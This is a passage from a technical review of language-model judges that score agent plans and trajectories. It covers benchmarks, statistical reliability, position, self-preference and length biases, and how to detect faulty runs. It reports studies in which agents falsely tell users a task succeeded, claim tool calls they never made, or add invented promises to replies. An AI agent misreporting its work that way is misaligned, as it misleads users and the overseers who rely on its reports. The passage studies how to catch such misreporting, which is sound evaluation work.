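If r = 0.5 and u = 0.5, r′ is 0.28. The scores also become less reliable, because the real differences shrink while the judge's random errors stay the same size. Halving the spread of real differences lowers reliability from 0.63 to 0.30. The attenuation formula then gives 0.28 × √(0.30 × 0.40), or about 0.10.

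So a judge whose scores had a true correlation of 0.5 with success over a wide range of plans might show a correlation of only 0.10 on ALFWorld, too small to distinguish from zero with 134 tasks. The value of u is only an illustration, since the averages don't show how much the plans differed. Qwen3.6-35B's search plans, which had the lowest average score and so more room to vary, did have the two highest average correlations for any model and way of acting, 0.158 and 0.181. But a judge whose scores were unrelated to success could have produced most of the other results.

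Differences in task difficulty also confound the correlations, because each one compares plans for different tasks. An excellent plan for a hard task may fail more often than a mediocre plan for an easy one. Someone choosing between plans for the same task doesn't have this problem.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A developer could find out which of these explanations matters by changing one part of the experiment at a time:

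| Change to the experiment | Likely cause of the low correlation if this raises it |
|---|---|
| Add plans with known faults, such as one without "unlock the door" | The original plans were too similar in quality |
| Give the same plans to an executor that follows them exactly | Agents departed from their plans |
| Run each plan ten times | Luck affected the outcomes |
| Average several scores for each plan | The judge was inconsistent |
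| Compare several plans for the same task | Some tasks were harder than others |
| Tell the judge where the objects are | The judge lacked facts about the situation |

For search plans, the judge should score each candidate by itself, and each candidate should get the same number of attempts as any other plan. It would also help to ask the judge for the plan's probability of success as well as the usual rating, since a judge may know that a sensible plan is risky.

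Running each plan ten times would raise the reliability of outcomes from 0.40 to 0.87, and averaging three scores would raise a reliability of 0.63 to 0.84. Testing four plans for each of the 134 tasks, with ten runs per plan on each of two kinds of executor, would take 10,720 runs. That is practical in a simulator, since Oota and colleagues ran search alone more than 15,000 times across their four sets of tasks.

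If the correlation stayed near zero after all these changes, the best explanation would be that the judge's criteria for a good plan have little to do with what makes plans succeed. Planorama already used part of this design by having several people follow each of two plans for the same question, but its plans had few serious faults.

### How accurate a judge has to be

Suppose two plans succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is higher, and a judge picks the better plan with probability a. Compared with picking at random, the judge raises the chance of success by

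(a − ½)(p₁ − p₂).

If two plans succeed 90% and 80% of the time, a judge that picks the better one 60% of the time raises the success rate by 1 percentage point over choosing at random, and a judge that picks it 80% of the time raises it by 3. If the worse plan succeeds only 50% of the time, the same judges add 4 and 12 points. Any accuracy above 50% helps, so the accuracy a developer needs depends on how much the plans differ and what the judgement costs.

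With more than two plans, the correlation between predictions and results is more useful than accuracy on pairs. Bansal and colleagues use a simple model in which predictions and results are both normally distributed. In this model, choosing the top-ranked option gives, on average, a fraction of the gain from choosing the best one, and that fraction equals the correlation (√R²). It is 70% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

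The same model links the correlation r to the share of pairs in the right order, which is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. It fits the venture rankings well. The best expert's correlation of 0.45 implies about 65% of pairs, and the actual figure was 67%. If a task's possible plans have success rates with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, choosing the top-ranked of four plans gives:

| Correlation with results | Pairs in the right order | Gain over a random choice |
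|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 56% | 1.9 points |
| 0.36 | 62% | 3.7 points |
| 0.70 | 75% | 7.2 points |
| 1.00 | 100% | 10.3 points |

Real judges of agents' work have captured from none to about 60% of the possible gain. In Oota and colleagues' test with three attempts and no written plan, the judge chose a trajectory after reading a summary of each. The last column shows a perfect judge's result on the same attempts.

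| Tasks and model | One attempt | Judge's choice of three | Perfect choice of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 44.0% | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 66.4% | 75.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4 | 38.4% | 41.0% | 51.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3.6-35B | 17.9% | 30.4% | 38.1% |
| WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 | 45.5% | 45.2% | 59.4% |
| WebArena, Qwen3.6-35B | 33.2% | 38.6% | 54.8% |

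This judge could see what the agent had done, so a judge who sees only the plans will probably capture less of the gain.

Oota and colleagues also had models choose one of the four planning modes (predefined, sequential, hierarchical or search) for each task before acting. These choices worked no better than the same choices shuffled among the tasks. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded on 46% of tasks when it chose the mode and 58% when it always used search. The models may have had little to gain from choosing, because repeating the best single mode solved almost as many tasks as trying all four.

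Information about past results sometimes helped the models choose a mode. On ALFWorld tasks, extra reasoning time lowered DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 72% to 66%, but the rate rose to 81% when the model was also given eight example tasks with the mode that had worked for each. The gains from examples were much smaller on the other sets of tasks.

All these calculations assume that a judge's errors are random. If a judge consistently favours a particular mistake, choosing from more plans makes the result worse. Suppose 30% of an agent's plans send the robot straight to the locked kitchen and the rest fetch the key first and succeed. A random choice succeeds 70% of the time. A visitor who doesn't know about the lock will choose a direct plan whenever there is one. With four plans, at least one is direct 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), so the visitor's choice succeeds only 24% of the time. With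 eight, it succeeds 6% of the time.

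## Where model judges fail on plans and agent records

A judge who sees the trajectory doesn't have to guess whether the kitchen was locked. But model judges still make many mistakes with trajectories, and some of these aren't caused by missing facts.

### Choosing between two trajectories

In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested judges on Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both agents in a pair have the same request and tools. The judge sees each agent's reasoning, tool calls and results, then picks the better trajectory.

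| Family | Pairs | Typical fault in the worse trajectory | Agreement between two people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Repeats calls, leaves out part of the task or ignores a change to the request | 0.71 |
| Error recovery | 361 | Repeats a failed call without changing it | 0.75 |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | Claims to have used a tool that it never called | 0.81 |
| Safety refusal | 51 | Helps with a harmful request, or refuses too late | 0.86 |

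About 70% of the trajectories came from ordinary runs by several models. The rest were altered, either by a program that might, for example, drop a budget limit, or by a language model that slightly weakened a good trajectory. In the planning pairs, the better and worse trajectories have nearly the same average length, so a judge can't do well just by preferring longer or shorter ones.

The table below gives the percentage accuracy of five judges. The first three are general language models that compare the two trajectories. RRM-32B also compares them, but its developers trained it specifically for judging. Inf-ORM-70B is a reward model that scores each trajectory separately.

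| Judge | Planning, one request: easy / hard | Planning, several turns: easy / hard | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Irrelevant tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 84.6 / 74.7 | 68.4 / 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.1 / 67.3 | 66.4 / 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 83.9 / 62.2 | 64.0 / 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |
| RRM-32B | 75.2 / 70.8 | 68.5 / 62.1 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 66.5 |
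| Inf-ORM-70B | 79.9 / 74.1 | 70.3 / 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average of the 21 judges. The type of judge mattered less than the kind of task. GPT-5 judged safety refusals best but did no better than guessing on hard multi-turn planning tasks (guessing would score 50%). The planning result comes from only 73 pairs, so its margin of error is about 11 points.

Accuracy also fell with input length. It was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Judges that compare two trajectories declined most steeply, probably because they have to read twice as much. However, the longest single trajectory has about 30,000 tokens and the averages are below 7,000, so the results for the longest inputs must rest on very few pairs. When length is counted in turns, judges did better on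 mid-length trajectories than on short or long ones. Judges that compare trajectories were right 60% of the time with up to five turns, 72% with 16 to 20, and 66% with more than 30. For reward models that score each trajectory separately, the figures were 57%, 65% and 52%.

Wang and colleagues also examined the judges' mistakes and found that when a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that carried out the original request. Judges also tended to prefer unnecessary tool calls to a direct answer, and to give credit for retrying a failed call even when the agent had changed nothing. The trajectory contained the relevant facts in all these cases, but the judges seem to have rewarded visible effort.

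### What the labels measure

These accuracy figures depend on labels that language models wrote. A panel of models scored each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the researchers paired high-scoring trajectories with lower-scoring ones. They then used a model to compare the two directly and check the order, and discarded pairs that remained in doubt. An accuracy of 70% therefore means a judge agreed with the models' labels on 70% of pairs. If the whole panel overlooked a fault, a judge that noticed it could be marked wrong.

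The researchers also had two people choose between the trajectories in 291 of the pairs, and a third person settle disagreements. The κ of 0.71 for complex planning measures how well the first two people agreed with each other, not with the panel. If each chose the first and second trajectory equally often, they agreed on about 85% of pairs. This shows that people answer the question fairly consistently, but not that the panel's labels match their answers.

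A separate test gives better evidence that the judges measure something useful. An agent attempted each task in a tool-use benchmark four times, and a judge chose one attempt. The benchmark's own program then scored that attempt, so the result did not depend on the labels from Plan-RewardBench.

| Who chose among the four attempts | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 49.4 |
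| RRM-32B | 52.4 |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.1 |
| Perfect choice | 61.5 |

Qwen-Plus achieved about half of the possible gain, while Llama-3.2-8B, which had scored 50.7% on Plan-RewardBench, achieved almost none. The panel's labels therefore seem to reflect some of what makes an attempt succeed, although the comparison included only five judges.

A model judge that predicts human preferences well may still be poor at recognising correct work. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 model judges on several benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on a benchmark of which answers human experts preferred, but twentieth on a benchmark of which answers were correct. The judges' scores on the preference benchmark were close together, so small differences could move a judge several places. But Llama's agreement with the benchmark labels (κ) also fell, from 0.47 on the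 preference benchmark to 0.28 on the correctness benchmark, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 0.49 to 0.88.

### Deciding whether a web agent succeeded

A judge can approve a run that failed or reject one that succeeded. AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of web-agent trajectories with verdicts from human experts, measures both kinds of error. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) uses it to compare rule-based checks with a model judge based on o4-mini, a small reasoning model. In the table, precision is the share of approved runs that succeeded, and recall is the share of successful runs that the method approved.

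| Tasks | Rules: precision | Rules: recall | o4-mini: precision | o4-mini: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 79.0% | 53.8% | 81.2% | 58.0% |
| VisualWebArena | 85.2% | 58.2% | 74.5% | 51.9% |
| WorkArena | 100% | 91.9% | 100% | 54.1% |
| WorkArena++ | 83.3% | 38.5% | 90.0% | 17.3% |

The rules missed many successes, perhaps because an agent can often reach a goal in a way that the rules' author didn't foresee. Over the whole collection, the rules had a recall of 55.9% and a precision of 83.8%. Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of reported successes to real ones, so the rules reported about two thirds as many successes as the experts did, and a developer relying on them would underestimate the agents.

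On VisualWebArena, a quarter of the runs the model judge approved had failed. But it also rejected nearly half of the successful runs, so it still undercounted successes overall. With the same method, a larger share of GPT-4o's approvals than o4-mini's went to failed runs. False approvals matter most when a developer trains an agent on the judge's verdicts, because each one rewards the agent for failing.

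### Detection and false alarms

Developers often test a judge by adding faults to good trajectories and counting how many of the altered trajectories it flags. This can be misleading because a judge that tends to flag trajectories whether or not they contain faults will flag many of the altered ones without detecting any of the faults.

Suppose a robot fetches the key, brings the drink and reports that it is on the table, and does this correctly in ten runs. A developer makes a faulty copy of each run in which the robot forces the door but sends the same final message. Three judges then look for faults:

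| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the final message | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 |
| Flags everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Checks each step | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 |

The judge who reads only the message seems to catch 60% of the faults, but it can't have noticed any, because the messages are identical. The last column exposes this. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, calls it paired discrimination:

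Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their sound originals flagged.

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk where an agent handles refund requests. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm that the order is eligible before paying or passing the case to a person. A script produced 100 correct runs, and a program made 300 copies of them, each with one fault. Four of the six fault types left the agent's reply to the customer unchanged: looking up the order again instead of the policy, looking up the policy for an invented product code, skipping the eligibility check and refunding the wrong amount.

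A judge based on Qwen2.5 14B, a small 2024 model, was given only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on which of these four faults they contained, and flagged their sound originals exactly as often. The rates differed between faults because the judge tended to flag replies about refunds, including 13 of 17 sound runs that ended in a full refund. Faults that could occur only in refund cases therefore seemed easier to catch.

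When the same model saw every step, with instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faulty runs and none of the 100 sound ones. The other two fault types changed the reply:

| Fault | Δ, reply only | Δ, checking each step |
|---|---|---|
| Four types that leave the reply unchanged | 0 | 1.00 |
| Agent stops too early | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Agent adds an invented promise to the reply | 0.16 | 0.18 |

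Checking the steps hardly helped the judge catch invented claims in the agent's reply. One reply claimed that the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the run. The judge went through all six steps, found each correct and approved the run. It caught an invented apology voucher all 8 times but caught the other three invented claims only once in 42 runs. A developer may therefore need a separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the steps. Mohammadi did not test such a check.

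The judge's results depended on its instructions as well as the information it saw. When the model was shown every step but told to judge only the reply, it reached a Δ of 0.69 on the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged. It caught every missing eligibility check and wrong amount, but only 6 of the 50 cases where the agent looked up the order instead of the policy. Taking a majority vote over three answers tripled the cost without a measurable benefit, because most mistakes occurred in all three. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults but had a Δ of about zero.

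The perfect result for step checking may not carry over to real agents. The test included only 100 sound runs, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, nearly half of the judge's warnings would be false. Faults were also harder to catch when Qwen2.5 14B did the work itself instead of following the script. A rule-based checker found faults in 13 of 60 runs, and in each the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13 runs and 4 of the other 47, while the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47.

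Subtracting a judge's false alarm rate from its detection rate can also change which judge looks best. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested whether three models could notice when one step in a mathematical argument no longer followed from the earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of the faulty steps and o4-mini caught 92.0%, but DeepSeek-V3.1 also rejected 29.6% of the correct steps, while o4-mini rejected 10.4%. The difference is 65.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 81.6 for o4-mini.

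The same experiment tested whether judges notice missing steps, which is close to judging a plan's completeness. When the researchers deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of an argument, the judges still rated its completeness about 3 out of 4 on average. An argument, like a plan, can read smoothly with much of it missing. A reference plan or a rubric helps partly because it gives the judge a list of required steps to check against.

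### Agents that wrongly report success

Agents sometimes tell a user that they have completed a task when they haven't. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with agents based on eight models. The simulation compares the final state of its database with the correct one, so it can show that a refund never went through even if the agent said it did. Of the 1,730 failures, 616 (36%) ended with a false claim of success. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

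Five model judges then read a selection of the conversations and estimated whether the agent had completed the task. Advani paired randomly chosen false reports of success with randomly chosen real successes, and measured how often a judge rated the false one as more likely to be a failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification and 0.59 when told to go through the conversation turn by turn. None of the judges was a model from 2026, so current models may do better.

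These judges had trouble even with step-by-step instructions, unlike the judge at Mohammadi's support desk. One likely reason is that Mohammadi's judge could compare each run with a short written procedure, whereas a judge of Advani's conversations had to work out which changes each customer's request required and whether the agent had made them all.

A simple statistical classifier, trained on the words in other conversations, scored about 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the judge. Those scores are a fairer comparison than one in which each flagged 10% of conversations, and the classifier found 72% of the false claims while the best judge found 13%. The second comparison exaggerates the gap because the published precision and recall figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test conversations contained false claims, but about 45% of the judge's did. Even a perfect judge that could flag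 only 10% of its conversations would find no more than about 22% of the false claims. The classifier also needs examples from the same kind of work. Its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

Advani also tested judges on agents that manage personal apps, where the best score was 0.54. This score is weak evidence about the judges because the test compares false claims of success with honest reports of failure. Every agent in the test had failed, so a judge that correctly called every run a failure would score 0.5.

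In the customer-service results, three of the judges rated failed runs with confident closing messages as considerably more complete than failed runs in which the agent admitted failure, which suggests why judges go wrong. More generally, a model judge's verdict can change with how the agent describes its work, even when the agent's actions are the same. The best remedy is evidence that the agent didn't write, such as the result of a program that checks the database for the refund.

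### The order of the options

Some errors come from how a developer sets up the comparison. For example, a judge may prefer whichever plan comes first, so its verdict changes when the order is swapped. A judge that guessed at random each time would also change its verdict on about half of all pairs.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that when the order of two summaries was swapped, four model judges reversed between 24% (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1) of their verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that with longer texts, GPT-4o-mini reversed 78.7% of its verdicts on one dataset. A rate so far above 50% means that it chose mostly by position.

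The order in which a model judge sees two options matters less when one is clearly better. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) had models compare texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were for students, and found that order mattered mostly when the two texts were ranked close together. This is a problem when choosing among an agent's candidate plans, which are often variations on one approach.

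Newer and larger judges tend to favor one position less overall, with some exceptions. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a small gap can still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped. If it picks whichever answer comes first on 12% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 12%, the two preferences cancel out in the average, but the order still decides 24% of its verdicts.

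Repeating an identical comparison won't reveal a judge's position bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same answers each time Norman and colleagues repeated a comparison, yet they had the strongest bias toward one position.

A better method is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) recommends, and accept a winner only if it wins both times. Balepur and colleagues did this with GPT-4o in Planorama. The method doubles the number of judge calls and leaves the reversed pairs without a winner. This is acceptable for a judge that reverses 24% of its verdicts, but few verdicts remain if the judge reverses 79%.

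### Judging one's own work

Model judges also tend to favour their own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve the high rank it gives them, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with independent judgements of the same answers.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used other models for the comparison. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

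bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 2. Because both ranks are for the same answer, a model doesn't appear biased merely for writing well. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. In simulated conversations with patients, the average was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

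Hiding the author's name therefore doesn't remove self-preference bias, and revealing the names reduced it slightly, by 0.09 places. Rubrics don't remove it either. Ansari and colleagues found the bias with and without a rubric, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in judgements of separate criteria.

Model judges may prefer their own work partly because of its writing style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story requirements, so the wording gave no clue to who had made them. The preference for their own selections disappeared, but it returned when the researchers labelled a selection as the judge's own, even if the label was false. Selections labelled as someone else's got lower scores. These labels named no model, which may be why they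 differed in effect from the names in the medical study.

A developer can reduce the problem by using a judge from a different model family than the planner, or a panel from several families, as Ansari and colleagues recommend. Wang and colleagues kept the models that judged Plan-RewardBench separate from those that produced its trajectories, but the separation was incomplete because GPT-5 made some of the edits and GPT-5.1 was one of the judges. Using another family doesn't help with mistakes that all the families share.

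### Length

The evidence no longer supports developers' earlier assumption that model judges generally prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011) across their 21 judges. That result could still hide a bias if the longer answers were worse on average, so adding filler to an answer is a more direct test. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Gemini and Llama judges favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer version was more complete, all five judges in the study chose it at least 88% of the time.

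Correcting for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes scored short wrong answers above longer correct ones. No adjustment works for every judge, so a developer has to test the judge being used, for example by having it score a padded copy of a good plan and a copy missing a necessary step.

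### Choosing between two plans or scoring each one

Irrelevant features can sway a model judge more when it compares two answers than when it scores each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open models choose between pairs of answers. Another model then rewrote each losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten answer won about 35% of the time. When the judges instead scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, the rewriting reversed only 9% of the preferences.

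The researchers also compared answers that followed their instructions equally well but differed in style. They told the judges to consider only the instructions and allowed them to declare a tie. The judges declared ties in 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, but gave equal scores 85% to 93% of the time when they scored the answers separately. Direct comparison seems to lead judges to find some difference, even an irrelevant one.

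Separate scores are of little use unless they distinguish good answers from bad ones. In a further test by Tripathi and colleagues, one of two answers broke some of its instructions but sounded more assertive. The judges still gave the better answer a higher score when they scored the two separately, but they were much less accurate when they compared them directly. The study used models from 2024 and excluded the GPT family, so the size of the effect may differ for current judges.

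However, separate scoring often gives two similar plans the same score. In Qu and colleagues' study of travel plans, it matched the experts less often than direct choices did, largely because of such ties. Separate scoring is therefore safer when a planner can gain by sounding confident, while comparing plans directly in both orders is more useful when someone has to choose between two nearly equal plans.
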